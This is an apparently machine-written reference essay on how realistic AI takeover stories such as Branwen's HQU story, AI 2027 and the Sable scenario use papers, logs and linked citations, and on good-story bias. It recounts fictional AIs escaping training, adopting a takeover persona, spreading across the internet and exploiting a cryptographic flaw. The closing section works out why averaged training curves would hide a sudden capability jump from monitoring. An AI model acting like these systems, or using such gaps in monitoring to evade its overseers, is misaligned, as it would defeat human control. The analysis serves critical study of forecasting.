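# Documentary, log and report formats in realistic AI takeover stories

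## Documentary stories of AI takeover and what drama leaves out

In an AI takeover, artificial intelligence systems gain control that humans cannot take back. Films and novels have depicted this for decades, mostly as a war between people and machines. In recent years, a few writers who want to describe it realistically have used the forms of real documents, such as research papers that link to other papers, logs that engineers keep while training a model, and dated reports with footnotes. *Documentary form* here means the layout and conventions of such documents when a writer uses them to tell a fictional story.

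The documentary form appeals largely because of a suspicion that drama gives a misleading picture of AI takeover. A story has to hold its audience, and many possible futures would not. A *dramatic filter* is a requirement of good storytelling that stops writers from depicting some possible futures, or makes them change those futures. If the futures left out are among the likelier ones, then someone who has learned about AI takeover from films has learned about less likely kinds of takeover.

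An event from Gwern Branwen's short story *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (2022), told as a film scene and as a log entry, illustrates the difference. In the story, a routine experiment at a fictional technology company produces a system that escapes and takes over the world. The event occurs at three in the morning, partway through training, when the system abruptly finds a new way of solving a whole class of tasks, and with it a concept of itself as an agent in a world.

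A film would probably stage this with a researcher who has stayed late. The lights in the machine hall behind her turn red row by row, a sentence that nobody typed appears on her screen, and when she picks up the telephone the line is dead. The training log for the same minute might hold this:

`03:00   step 412,000   mean reward 0.731 (previous 0.729)   loss 1.84   status: running`

(Reward is the score that training pushes up, and loss is the error that it pushes down.) Neither version is a quotation, but the log line is close to what Branwen describes. In his story nobody is watching the graphs at that hour, and anyone who had looked would have seen a small bump in an average over many tasks, no larger than the usual noise. Unlike the log line, the film scene depends on a person in the room and a sign she can read while there is still time to act. But the log line is dull, and a reader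 who sees it without an explanation will skip it.

### Four works

Four works from 2022 to 2025 show the range of these stories. Branwen's story bases many of its invented details on real machine learning research, and its headings mark time from one second to one century. He wrote it to help readers imagine a *hard takeoff* that uses only the kinds of neural network and effects of scale that researchers already knew about in 2022. In a hard takeoff, AI goes from roughly human to far superhuman ability within hours, days or weeks.

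*AI 2027* (April 2025) is a scenario report, an account of an imagined future with dates and footnotes, written like a forecast or briefing. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean wrote its content for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts the future of AI. They say their goal is predictive accuracy, and they include two endings.

Joshua Clymer's "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (2025) is a single-author scenario. The AI Futures Project pays $2,500 for a high-quality alternative to its own scenario, and its *About Us* page lists Clymer's, under a slightly different title, among the earlier ones good enough to have earned that payment.

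The fourth is the middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An invented company, Galvanic, trains a model named Sable, and the story follows Sable to human extinction. It has the most ordinary form of the four, a narrative inside a book of argument. Unusually, Yudkowsky and Soares also explain in the book's online *Resources for Part II* why they wrote the story as they did, and they insist that it is not a prediction.

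Reviewers and interviewers seem to choose labels for these stories based on their format. *Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland on Their AI 2027 Report* (Frazier, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025), a podcast episode in which two of the writers of *AI 2027* took part, calls that work a "report". The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* calls the Sable story a "sci-fi parable". Two labels prove little, and the works' different stated aims explain part of the difference. Still, every event in both works set after its publication date was made up.

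### Why good stories feel probable

The suspicion of drama has a standard statement, and it is older than any of these works. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it in a paper about dangers that could destroy intelligent life from Earth or permanently cut down its potential. Most of the paper goes through such dangers one at a time. Near the end Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, asks whether human psychology gives any reason to revise the estimates, and there he introduces *good-story bias*, his name for overrating the probability of futures that make good stories. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

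1. People's sense of which futures are plausible comes in large part from television, films and novels, because much of what they hear about the future reaches them as entertainment.
2. The people who make entertainment pick futures that make good stories.
3. A future that someone has watched many times feels familiar, and what feels familiar feels real.
4. So people's intuitions probably overrate the futures that make good stories and underrate the rest.

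Bostrom offers the first step as a supposition and gives only an example for the second. He asks when anyone last saw a film in which humankind suddenly goes extinct, with no warning and no other civilisation to take its place. That future may be much more probable than one in which human heroes beat back monsters or robot warriors, but it would be no fun to watch, so hardly anyone films it. An audience that has never seen it may then find it far-fetched.

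Bostrom concludes that someone who accepts this argument should raise their credence in boring hypotheses and lower it in dramatic ones. Among the dangers to humanity, probability should move towards those that would be hard to sell as a story. He adds that the total probability of all the dangers together should possibly rise as well. That rise is uncertain because a future in which AI development slows down, institutions more or less cope and nothing much happens would also be hard to sell as a film. If audiences underrate dull disasters, they presumably underrate dull survival too, and the argument does not establish which of the two should gain more probability.

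Bostrom is cautious about the psychology and calls the data on biases in estimating risk ambiguous. Some of it suggests large errors: about three quarters of motorists think they drive more safely than the typical driver, and in one survey almost half of all sociologists expected to become one of the top ten in their field. But those errors concern people's opinion of themselves, which has little to do with films. The common belief that the public overrates heavily publicised risks, such as plane crashes and murders, is more relevant, but he cites a then-recent study whose data fitted the assumption that the public estimates risks rationally, with a slight distortion. He also warns that even firm evidence about personal risks could not safely be applied to the extinction of a species.

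*Beware the science fiction bias in predictions of the future* makes a more concrete comparison, between the 2011 film *Contagion* and the pandemic that began in late 2019. Larry Brilliant, who had helped eradicate smallpox, advised the film-makers. According to the essay, the film's virus still killed 25 to 30 percent of infected people in every age group, within 48 hours of infection. The real virus killed between 0.005 and 1 percent of infected people under 70, usually at least two weeks after exposure, and took about four months to lead to lockdowns around the world. The film's virus was deadlier and faster than the real one, as Bostrom would expect.

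However, the comparison relies on one film, which the essay's author chose. The makers of *Contagion* also didn't claim to forecast the next pandemic. They imagined a bad one, and worse diseases than the one that arrived are possible. But the comparison does show that expert advice doesn't remove the filter. Brilliant could presumably have told the producers what a milder virus would look like, but a film about people who recover at home within a week might not have sold tickets.

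### What an author's choice is evidence of

Bostrom's argument concerns the audience. Yudkowsky considered the author instead and reached a harsher conclusion. He first used the phrase "generalization from fictional evidence" in a 2003 talk, according to *Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, an entry on the discussion site LessWrong, and later wrote an essay about it.

Yudkowsky (2007) reports in *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* that more than half the time he brings up advanced AI, people first mention *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Isaac Asimov's robots. They reason as though the events had happened somewhere, perhaps on another planet, and could serve as a precedent. For example, when somebody proposes building a very smart AI, somebody else asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war. They do this even though they don't believe the films, and nobody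 hid in a fallout shelter on 29 August 1997, the day of the nuclear war in the Terminator story.

The mistake lies in how the example was selected. A historian can list failed empires because empires have failed, whereas a filmgoer can cite a machine uprising because a scriptwriter thought it would work on screen. *[SEQ RERUN] The Logical Fallacy of Generalizing from Fictional Evidence*, a later summary on the same site, argues that writers invent and select the statements in fiction for the purposes of fiction, so these are an unrepresentative sample, and a model of the world built on them will be a bad one. More films about robot wars do not help, because they are evidence only about the film industry.

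Yudkowsky suggests that fiction can still carry a little information about the future, though indirectly. In a discussion about whether linking brains to computers would make people much more intelligent, somebody cited Tunç Blumenthal from Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*. Blumenthal is the most technologically advanced of the book's travellers and yet not all that powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware, then noticed that he was defending the record of a man who had never existed. He could properly have said only that Vinge chose to cripple the character, and that an honest forecast may or may not have been among Vinge's reasons.

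A detail in a story is evidence about the world to the extent that the author included it out of belief rather than for the plot, and knows the subject. Vinge never said which details he thought likely, so it is hard to tell which ones reflect his beliefs. This is much clearer for *AI 2027*, which says that it aimed at accuracy. Its scenario therefore deserves as much weight as the forecast behind it, and the scenes add no further evidence.

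The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the AI Futures Project's material in a more engaging style, and the project jokes that "the fun parts of the story are his and the boring parts are ours". A reader who finds one sentence livelier than those around it therefore cannot tell whether the liveliness was in the original forecast or was added in the rewrite.

(Yudkowsky has a further complaint, that a story must commit itself to one course of events where an analyst would spread probability over many. It is a separate argument, and it would hold even for a story that no dramatic filter had touched.)

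### A selection of unknown strength

Together, the two arguments make it very hard to deny that selection takes place. They don't establish how strong it is, and a little arithmetic shows how much depends on its strength.

Suppose that audiences meet dramatic futures *R* times as often as dull ones, and that a dramatic future is *s* times as likely to become a story as a dull future of equal probability. Then the ratio of the real probabilities, dramatic to dull, is *R*/*s*. This is generous to fiction, since it assumes that without this filter writers would pick futures in proportion to their probability. If *R* is 100 and *s* is 10, dramatic futures are still ten times as probable as dull ones, and films are roughly right about which kind to expect. If *s* is 1,000 instead, dull futures are ten times as probable, and films are wrong about which kind to expect. Bostrom's argument implies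 that *s* is greater than 1, but neither he nor Yudkowsky offers a way to measure it.

People who have just learned about good-story bias tend to take the argument too far. It shows that the familiarity of dramatic futures is no reason to believe in them, but it gives no reason to think them false. Someone who expected a robot war because of *The Terminator* should return to whatever they would have believed without the film, which depends on the ordinary arguments about machines and war.

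The essay on science fiction bias proposes three questions to ask of any prediction: whether it could be the plot of a successful book or film, whether it would make for "interesting" times, and whether it promises events within the next three or four decades. Three yeses are grounds for a little more scepticism. All four takeover stories would get three yeses. But any forecast of a large change in the near future, even a correct one, would get a yes on the last two questions, as would a 2018 prediction of a worldwide pandemic within a few years.

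Drama counts against a prediction when the person who made it was trying, knowingly or not, to be interesting. *Good-Story Bias*, a wiki entry by steven0461, Crowley and colleagues, describes the bias as the result of optimising predictions to sound good as stories, when nature does not optimise for good stories. On this account, it is useful to ask how a given scenario came about, and some answers are on record for the Sable story.

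Yudkowsky and Soares explain their choices in the Sable scenario on the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They chose the setup because it is "plausible and easy to write". For Sable's expansion, they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among those they found plausible, so that readers could follow it. The video makers AI in Context then simplified the story further for a 40-minute film that also had to cover the book's main arguments. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* lists the changes and names simplicity as one of the two main reasons for them. It cites the large suite of mathematical problems that Sable works on in the book and the several waves of the book's pandemic as examples of what a short film has no room for.

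These modest alterations don't necessarily mean that the filter is weak, because a list of edits only covers changes made after someone decided to tell the story. The stronger selection probably happens earlier, when writers pass over some futures without drafting them, and there is no record of those choices.

### Stories as sources of hypotheses

People who like science fiction can reply that they treat a story as a suggestion to examine on its merits, not as evidence, and that a suggestion can come from anywhere.

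Yudkowsky anticipated this answer and did not accept it. He argues that when a question has an enormous number of possible answers, most of the evidence is needed to find the right candidate, and comparatively little to confirm it. He counts evidence in bits, each of which doubles the odds in favour of a claim. As an illustration, he treats something as specific as the world of *The Matrix* as a 100-bit proposition, with starting odds of about 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. Ninety-eight bits of evidence bring the odds to 1 to 4, at which point the idea starts to be worth considering, and ten more bring them to 256 to 1. A person who opens the discussion by asking whether machines will keep humans in capsules has skipped the first ninety-eight bits. The discussion then focuses on a scenario taken from a film, without evidence for singling it out, and neglects countless others that are equally well supported.

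The objection works well against a debate that starts from *The Matrix* and never moves beyond it, but less well against someone who takes only one mechanism from a story. A commenter under the essay brings up *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, a novel in which an AI's built-in morality breaks down when conditions change in ways its designer did not foresee. The commenter asks whether one may cite the novel to show how this could happen, without pretending that it has happened before. This is probably acceptable, because "rules that a designer wrote for one set of conditions can fail under another" is a short claim that needs few bits, and people can check it against real software.

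There is little testimony on how often stories yield something of that kind, and most of it is discouraging. Another commenter under the essay had collected science fiction about intelligence enhancement and was surprised by how few useful ideas it held about the consequences. In the discussion of *Fictional Evidence vs. Fictional Insight*, a reader who values literary fiction highly as a source of social insight rates science fiction far lower, except for another story by Vinge. But a reply under Yudkowsky's essay points out that avoiding science fiction doesn't make people think clearly about the future. They tend to picture the present with jetpacks, while someone who has read a hundred different futures at least knows that more than one is possible.

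The AI Futures Project makes the best case from experience for writing detailed scenarios. Its writers say that working out a complete scenario made them notice questions and connections they had missed, and changed their minds about how likely some things were. They also cite a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021. They concede that it got many things wrong, but say it correctly predicted chain-of-thought reasoning, broad controls on AI chip exports and training runs costing $100 million. The team is judging its own executive director's work, and the 2021 piece was more a forecast in narrative form than a story. Still, the example suggests that writing out a sequence of events in detail can reveal true things that a list of trends would not.

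So the reply mostly succeeds, provided somebody then argues for the hypothesis without relying on the story. But checking only removes bad hypotheses, so it can't supply a missing one. If every candidate came from a story that somebody found worth telling, even the most careful reader will never consider the futures that weren't dramatic enough to become stories.

### Six demands of drama

Drama tends to leave out futures that lack one or more of six things: a survivor, an even contest, a warning in time, a few central characters, a recognisably human motive and an ending with a point. The list is this reference's own, based on Bostrom's examples, Yudkowsky's complaints and writers' remarks on their own choices, and others might divide it differently. Each item has exceptions, some of them brilliant, so the list describes only a tendency.

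A story normally needs a survivor, somebody who lives through the main events and can register what they meant. Bostrom's sudden extinction is the clearest example of a scenario that doesn't meet this requirement. Everybody dies in the same instant and no other civilisation takes over, so there is no point of view from which to continue the story.

The demand for an even contest, in which neither side wins too soon, does the most to shape films about AI. In *The Matrix*, the machines neither look after humanity in a utopia nor wipe it out at once, rebel city included, and the essay on science fiction bias observes that this balance is just right for a cool story. Bostrom mentions in a footnote the hypothesis that robots of roughly human ability will exterminate humanity in a conventional war. He notes that it is common in the mass media and considers its probability extremely small. Films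 that need an even contest leave out the case where a machine is so much more capable than its opponents that it takes control in a single move, without a war. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who believe in this mismatch, made their story more of a contest. They say they made Galvanic, the company in the story, fairly careful in order to provide a challenge to Sable, the AI.

A drama also needs *a warning in time*, because the warning gives the characters a decision to make. Bostrom sees a bias towards happy endings in fiction about the end of the world and names two exceptions, the film *Dr. Strangelove* and Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach*. Both end terribly, but both still give their characters a warning. The generals and politicians in the film know that the bombers are on their way, and the people in the novel wait months for the fallout to reach them. This requirement excludes a future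 in which a training run looks ordinary on every graph, the system behaves ordinarily after release, and the first sign of trouble comes when there is nothing left to decide.

Audiences follow individuals more easily than populations, so stories centre on a few characters. That leaves out processes that have no villain and that no individual starts or could stop. Bostrom describes a future in which evolutionary pressure slowly erodes what humans value. In a related scenario, competitors race to colonise space, and selection favours those that use all their resources to send out more probes. The damage might take a very long time to unfold, but near-term choices could make it unavoidable.

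Because drama needs *a humanly recognisable motive*, writers give fictional machines hatred, ambition or a wish for freedom. Bostrom's counter-example is a superintelligence that is given a mathematical problem and, to solve it, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked the question. The machine has nothing against this person and only needs the atoms. A scriptwriter would want a grudge, since the real explanation tends to come across as a joke.

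Finally there is *an ending with a point*: a victory, a punishment for arrogance, or at least a last image that makes sense of what went before. Bostrom calls one of the futures he lists technological arrest, in which humanity never reaches a far more advanced civilisation because the difficulties are too great. He counts it as an existential disaster because of everything that would never exist, yet the people in it might live ordinary lives. Research goes on for a while, the results get smaller, and the funding moves to something else. A novelist could begin that story anywhere and would have to pick an arbitrary place to stop, because nothing in the events would bring it to a close.

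## Citations linked inside the story

A writer who meets all six of these demands can still make up the technology. In *Terminator 2*, the company that builds the murderous computer works from a chip that a robot from the future left behind, and engineers in the audience have no real chip to compare it with. Branwen gave up most of this freedom in *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* by limiting himself to a takeoff "using only known sorts of NN [neural network] & scaling effects". Scaling effects are the improvements, sometimes including new abilities, that come from making networks larger and training them on more data.

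Read strictly, the rule forbids only a new kind of network or a secret discovery about intelligence. The author can still use a familiar kind of network at a size nobody has built, and can invent anything about cryptocurrencies, biology or governments, all of which matter to the plot.

A *linked citation* is a hyperlink inside a story to a real paper or event, which the author offers as support for a detail. Branwen put them on his technical phrases because a reader can't tell from a sentence alone whether the technology in it is real. HQU, the system the story's researcher is training, at one point learns "implicit tree search à la MuZero", and the phrase links to material on MuZero, a real program from the AI company DeepMind that learned Go, chess and video games without being given the rules.

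Novelists included sources in science fiction long before 2022. Michael Crichton wrote *The Andromeda Strain* (1969) as the report of a scientific crisis, with a bibliography at the back, and Peter Watts ended *Blindsight* (2006) with notes on research behind its ideas about consciousness. Links are easier to follow than a printed list because each one is attached to the relevant phrase and opens in a second, so readers don't have to match sources to sentences or find a library.

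That matters because a citation nobody can follow only makes a text look well sourced. A joke in the LessWrong discussion of the story shows this, perhaps by accident, in three comments that all look very well sourced. The first argues with mock solemnity that CelestAI, a friendlier machine from *My Little Pony* fan fiction, is much more likely to come into existence than Branwen's, and it is full of web addresses. A reply meant to debunk it quotes an interview with the cartoon's creator dated March 2023, the year after the story came out, with the link tagged as dead. A further reply disputes that one with six numbered references.

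### A page that hides its sources

Readers who open the story on Branwen's own site don't see the links at first. He got the idea of hiding them after publication, when he asked LessWrong readers whether the page should give the story twice, first without links and then with all of them.

Branwen wanted readers to come away from the first reading with a bad impression, thinking that the story was technobabble and that nothing remotely like it existed. On the second reading, they would notice a paper behind one phrase, then behind another, and start to reconsider. He called this defamiliarization, the literary term for making something familiar look strange. In a later comment, he hoped that people would learn from the nonfiction references and think about them more flexibly, instead of treating each as an isolated result of minor interest.

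But the plan needed readers who would go through the story twice and open some of the sources, and Branwen suspected he was greatly overestimating how many would. Another commenter guessed that ten people would skim for every one who read both versions, though he came to support the idea anyway because it sounded fun.

Branwen settled on a single copy of the text and a display setting called *reader mode*. He didn't want a button, because first-time readers almost never use a feature that they have to switch on. On this page the setting is therefore on from the start, and in his description a visit goes like this:

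1. The page loads as a plain science fiction story, with no underlines, link icons, footnotes or sidebar.
2. A reader who rests the pointer on a linked phrase sees the hidden formatting come back. According to *reader-mode.js*, an unsigned description of the site's code, this takes a quarter of a second. Holding down the Alt key also shows the links, and clicking on a hidden one does nothing.
3. When the reader scrolls to the end of the story, reader mode switches off for good and all the links appear.
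4. At the end there is also a link to a bibliography, a separate page that lists the linked works with their annotations, so that a reader can go through the sources without hovering over each phrase.

The rest of the site works similarly. *Design Of This Website*, Branwen's account of how he built it, calls the principle "semantic zoom", meaning that a page shows a little at first and more when the reader asks. Resting the pointer on a visible link brings up an abstract or excerpt, and clicking opens the source, often from a copy stored in case the original disappears. Software extracts some of these annotations from the sources, and people write others by hand. An abstract summarizes what a paper found, but the reader still has to work out how that finding relates to the sentence in the story.

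Few readers seem likely to go that far. Branwen doubted that many people used the site's bibliographies, partly because the link normally sits among a page's metadata, which he joked nobody reads. At least one reader later reported using reader mode as he had intended.

The design also has a drawback that Branwen doesn't mention. He described the effect as a one-two punch, in which readers reach the end and suddenly realise that the technobabble was all real. This is a plot twist, placed where a thriller would put it, and it happens before readers have checked any of the sources. They have only seen that some words are now underlined. One LessWrong commenter wrote that the overwhelming number of hyperlinks produced mild existential terror, and was impressed that every one led to a clear example of feasibility. Other readers disagreed, including some who had looked closely at the links.

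### What a link can support

When a link sits on a phrase in a story, a reader could take it as support for any of these claims:

- *Existence*: the component is real. Somebody has built this kind of network, or observed this effect.
- *Combination*: the components work together in the way the story describes.
- *Occurrence*: the event in the story would happen.

A link normally supports only the claim that an effect exists. A research paper reports what one system did in one experiment. If nobody has yet built the combination in the story, the author has no experiment on it to cite, and the event itself is fictional. A paper can make the combination more credible, for instance by showing that an effect persists as networks grow, but the story's author has to supply the remaining steps.

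The story's use of *grokking* is a small example. Grokking is when a network first memorises its training examples and then, much later, abruptly starts to do well on examples it has never seen. Researchers first reported it in small networks learning tasks such as modular arithmetic. In the story, it happens to HQU in the section headed "1 Day", on the way to a sudden gain in ability. The link supports the existence of grokking, but it doesn't establish that a huge network learning many tasks at once would grok general competence. One technically minded commenter asked why the story needed grokking when some other sudden gain would have served, and thought the reference didn't help motivate the events.

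The plot's turning point depends even more on combination. HQU runs its internal model of the world forward from a random piece of text in Common Crawl, a real archive of web pages that developers use as training data. The text leads it to Clippy, an imagined AI that takes over the world. HQU uses its own reward estimate to score Clippy's actions and gets an enormous number. It doesn't know whether it is Clippy, but even a tiny chance makes the expected value huge, so it acts as Clippy would.

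Common Crawl and networks that predict rewards both exist, and the web has plenty of writing about machines that turn everything into paperclips. But a commenter asked how HQU could compare two reward estimates that measure entirely different things, since one might simply use bigger numbers. The same commenter doubted that training would produce a system that maximises expected reward. In their view, training strengthens whatever action came before a reward, which doesn't have to make the network want reward itself. Both questions about how the parts would behave together are open, and the plot depends on the answers.

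For the story's events to occur, the right text has to come up at the right stage of training, in a run that someone started to satisfy a reviewer. No source could show that this would happen.

Part of the confusion arises because the links don't show what they are meant to support. The site's current *style guide* separates citations, where a specific work supports a claim, from ordinary links in running prose. A citation should usually appear as a surname and a year, while an ordinary link may be placed on whatever words are natural. The story's MuZero link uses natural wording, so a reader can take it as evidence for the phrase or as a pointer for people who don't know what MuZero is, and the two uses call for different standards.

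### Whether MuZero learned to search

The MuZero link led to the most precise argument in the discussion of *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*. A program that plays by *tree search* works through its possible moves, the replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on. The search is explicit if programmers have written this procedure into the software, and implicit if the network would do something equivalent inside its own calculations without that code.

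A commenter called LGS objected that the link had originally gone to the MuZero paper, which could not show that a network learns to search implicitly because MuZero has explicit tree search built in. The link now led to a collection of many papers, and LGS could not tell which was supposed to support the phrase.

Another commenter, nostalgebraist, thought this misread the paper. During training, MuZero uses explicit search to find better moves than the network would choose alone, then trains the network to propose those moves itself. People usually run the finished program with explicit search too, and it plays better that way, but this only shows that many passes through a network beat a single pass. The network may still have learned to do some searching of its own.

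LGS replied that on this account MuZero at most *attempts* to learn tree search, and asked where the paper showed that it had succeeded. LGS offered to concede the point if the network could beat humans at Go with the explicit search switched off.

I think most readers of the exchange would agree that LGS is right about the narrow question, because nostalgebraist claims only that the paper allows for implicit search, not that it demonstrates it.

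The proposed test wouldn't settle the wider question, though. A network might beat humans at Go through intuition alone, without search, or it might search internally and still lose. To find out whether it searches, we would have to examine what it computes, because wins and losses are poor evidence of that.

Changing the link didn't help, because a reader who wants to check the phrase now has more sources to choose from and less idea which one to open. The new link apparently goes to the site's *‘MuZero’ directory*, which lists works such as *Learning to Search With MCTSnets* and a 2017 paper on tree-structured networks. Judging by their titles, some of these bear on the question more directly than MuZero does. The directory also lists a paper with "surprising negative results" for another kind of tree search.

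### Parts without a blueprint

The most damaging technical complaint came from a reader who knew most of the ideas in the story and had already read many of the linked papers. This reader read the first few sections several times but still couldn't form a picture of HQU that fit everything in the story's description of it.

The researcher in the story is running an evolutionary search, in which a program tries many variants of a learning system and keeps the ones that do best. The search has at least two loops, an inner one in which each variant learns its tasks and an outer one that selects among the variants. The reader asked which loop HQU is. If HQU is a single run of the inner loop, its model of the world would vanish when the run ends, and the next run would have to start from nothing. The outer loop learns very slowly and needs a vast number of inner runs even for trivial problems.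 If the computers of the story's year can perform that many runs of something so clever, slightly simpler systems ought to have been dangerous already, and the reader asked why they hadn't "already eaten the world".

This complaint is about combination, so it would stand even if every link were sound. The reader allowed that this might be a more literal reading than Branwen intended. But the story's preface promises a grounding in the research literature, which invites a literal reading.

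One commenter, however, felt that the critics were mostly picking at examples without addressing the central claims. Branwen made a related argument when a specialist in cryptographic proofs criticised a different part of the story, in which the system copies itself from a supercomputer to ordinary machines across the internet. The specialist expected the system to run at least 100,000 times slower on those machines, partly because messages can arrive in under 100 nanoseconds inside a supercomputer but take tens of milliseconds between data centres.

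Branwen replied that much of the work divides into pieces that hardly need to communicate. He cited a project in which volunteers trained a small language model over the internet with about a fivefold slowdown. He added that the system doesn't have to train the way a critic imagines, because any method that works once is enough, including breaking into another supercomputer.

Neither number was measured on anything like HQU. The delay between data centres matters only to the extent that the machines have to wait for each other, and the five-fold slowdown comes from small models. Branwen's last point is a good reason to think some route might work, but it shifts the argument from the particular techniques documented in the links to a general claim that a capable enough system would find a way.

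### A flaw that nobody has seen

The same specialist also objected to the part of the story where HQU finds a flaw in a *zero-knowledge proof* system. Such a system lets someone prove a statement, for instance that a payment is valid, without revealing the details behind it. The flaw is in how the system handles *floating-point numbers*, the rounded format in which computers commonly store fractions.

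The specialist says nobody uses zero-knowledge proofs over floating-point numbers. Practical systems use whole numbers, typically about 256 bits long, and floating-point arithmetic is very poorly suited to these proofs. With floating-point numbers, a proof that now takes about a second and tens of kilobytes might take minutes or hours and megabytes.

Branwen answered the specialist that he knew about the inefficiency and had chosen the flaw deliberately, because he thinks people in this field keep building bad ideas. Cryptocurrencies have a long record of absurd mistakes, and he mentioned one, worth billions of dollars, whose designers had used ternary numbers instead of binary. A hastily built new system could easily end up using floating-point arithmetic by accident, through a library or a wrong setting.

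Here too the components exist, but the specialist had never heard of a system that combined zero-knowledge proofs with floating-point errors. Branwen's defence is that programmers often do foolish things. That is a strong reason to expect *some* embarrassing flaw for a capable attacker to find, but a much weaker reason to expect this one. The specialist suggested replacements, including a weakness like the one that affected the currency Monero in 2017. Using that weakness would hardly have changed the plot, and the link could have pointed to a real failure.

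The specialist argued that if Branwen's citations were unreliable in a field the specialist knew, there was little reason to trust the ones about neural networks. This is a sensible way to test an author, but it depends on the tester being right. The specialist had also objected to a slang word in Branwen's opening, and had to concede when Branwen produced dictionary entries. Branwen's rule concerned neural networks and scaling. Carelessness about cryptocurrencies would be some evidence of carelessness about networks, but fairly weak, since he had spent far more effort on the networks.

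### The charge of flooding the reader

The commenter Jiro called the links "a Gish Gallop", the debating tactic of producing so many arguments that an opponent has no time to answer them all. LGS said that many of the links did not support the claims they were attached to.

One commenter replied that the arguments in a Gish gallop are independent, so when one fails the speaker moves on to the next without acknowledging it, whereas the story's links support successive steps of a single argument. The commenter added that nobody could make a long argument if people weren't allowed to give sources for each step. Rob Bensinger objected to the implied accusation of dishonesty. He described the kind of criticism he would have welcomed, in which someone opened the first three references and explained what was wrong with each.

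The structural reply is correct, but it means that links expose the story to refutation in a way that a gallop does not. A chain of twenty steps breaks if one necessary step fails, whereas a speaker with twenty independent arguments can lose nineteen and still have one left. In practice Branwen can often replace a broken step, as the specialist's suggestions about cryptocurrency show, but then the defence depends on a replacement being available.

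The structural reply doesn't address the reader's time, either. Adding a link takes a minute, but checking one may take fifteen minutes or more, and at that rate a hundred links would take at least twenty-five hours. Most people who check at all will do what Bensinger suggested and try a few, which can easily miss the bad ones. If 30 percent of a story's links don't support their phrases, a reader who opens three at random will still find three good ones about a third of the time (0.7³ ≈ 0.34). Opening ten is a much better test, since all ten would be good only about 3 percent of the time (0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.03). But even opening every link might not reveal that the parts don't fit together.

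Much of the thread then became an argument about the word "plausible". The commenter habryka had called Jiro's charge plausible, and later put the probability that Jiro was right at around 1 percent. This astonished Bensinger, who took the word to mean at least 10 percent, and several others offered their own definitions. The argument is relevant here because readers praised the story itself as plausible. Linked citations do a lot to make a scenario plausible in habryka's sense, which is only that it doesn't look impossible, but much less to show that its probability is 10 percent, or even 1 percent.

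### The same links in another story

Branwen's links did restrict what he could invent. If he had given HQU a kind of memory that no network has, or had a lightning strike make it intelligent, anyone who clicked the links could have seen that he had broken his rule. The arguments over MuZero and floating-point numbers are evidence of this restriction, since a writer of ordinary science fiction never has to face such arguments. Linked citations are a fairly good check on freely invented technology, provided that a few readers know the subject and follow the links.

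They don't restrict the choice of events. One admirer asked for an equally detailed story in which the takeoff happens the following week, inside the cyberwarfare systems of a great power. The AI would model itself on "Pootie the Russia maximizer" instead of Clippy, and would still turn out friendly. Another commenter asked why HQU, having read so much of the web, couldn't equally conclude from old posts about well-behaved AI that it was one of those. Either story could keep most of Branwen's bibliography, and so could a story in which the same steps come in a different order or take ten years. (Some readers also doubted that the system could manufacture what it needs near the end, which is an objection to the plot more than to any source.)

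The bibliography would fit a version of the story in which nothing goes wrong equally well. In that version, the small bump in the graph at three in the morning turns out to be noise, the run finishes, and the researcher adds the error bars his reviewer asked for.

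## Logs, timestamps and the pace of events

That bump would appear in a *training log*, the running record of measurements that software keeps while a model trains. A programmer decides in advance what goes into it. The basic example in Hugging Face's *Trackio documentation*, the manual for one logging program, records only a loss of 0.05 and advances the step counter by one. A programmer who also wants to record accuracy has to add it. A summary of a finished run is shorter still. A sample table in Forgather's *Logs analysis*, the manual for another tool, gives each run one row with its name, number of steps, time, loss, evaluation result and speed.

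Engineers sometimes keep a logbook in words as well. Meta published one with its language model OPT-175B in 2022, and Meta AI's *Democratizing access to large-scale language models with OPT-175B* describes it as a full account of the day-to-day training. According to Lockwood, in *OPT-175B*, the logbook has 114 pages and follows the on-call engineers who kept the run going for about two months. Lockwood calculates that the job was running for only 52 to 59 percent of that time.

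*ML Engineering* (2024), an online handbook, lists several such logbooks and rates them among the best sources on unstable training. They are useful partly because published papers leave out the problems. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) criticizes polished reports for omitting "the 2 a.m. dataloader debugging sessions" (a dataloader is the software that feeds data to the model).

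Neither kind of record shows much about what the model has learned. Loss doesn't show how the network arrives at its predictions. Von Csefalvay's *The post-training instrument cluster* describes runs in which the loss kept falling and the other usual measurements looked perfect until the quality of the model's output suddenly collapsed. The only earlier sign was a slight shift in a quantity that nobody was monitoring.

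### The bump at three in the morning

In *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World*, the graphs for HQU come from TensorBoard, a real program that draws curves from training logs. One curve shows HQU's overall reward on its tasks, and the other shows its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text and other data. Both are averages over a huge range of work, so a large change on a single task can barely move either curve.

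Suppose the reward is an average over 1,000 equally weighted groups of tasks, each scored from 0 to 1. If one group goes from near-total failure (0.10) to near-mastery (0.90) overnight, the average rises by 0.80 / 1,000 = 0.0008. If the average normally varies by about 0.005 from one entry to the next, that rise is about a sixth of the usual variation, and nobody would see it on the graph.

An analyst could still find the change later by comparing the average of many entries before and after it. If the fluctuations are independent, about 700 entries on each side are enough to show the difference clearly (at three standard errors). At one entry a minute, the 700 entries after the change would take nearly twelve hours to collect, and HQU escapes before its researcher gets up. The method also assumes that the other 999 groups don't change, but they would, because the model is still learning.

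The same change would be obvious to someone who had a separate graph for each of the 1,000 groups and opened the right one. If the groups wobble independently, each group's curve wobbles by about 0.16 (0.005 × √1,000), and a jump of 0.80 is five times that.

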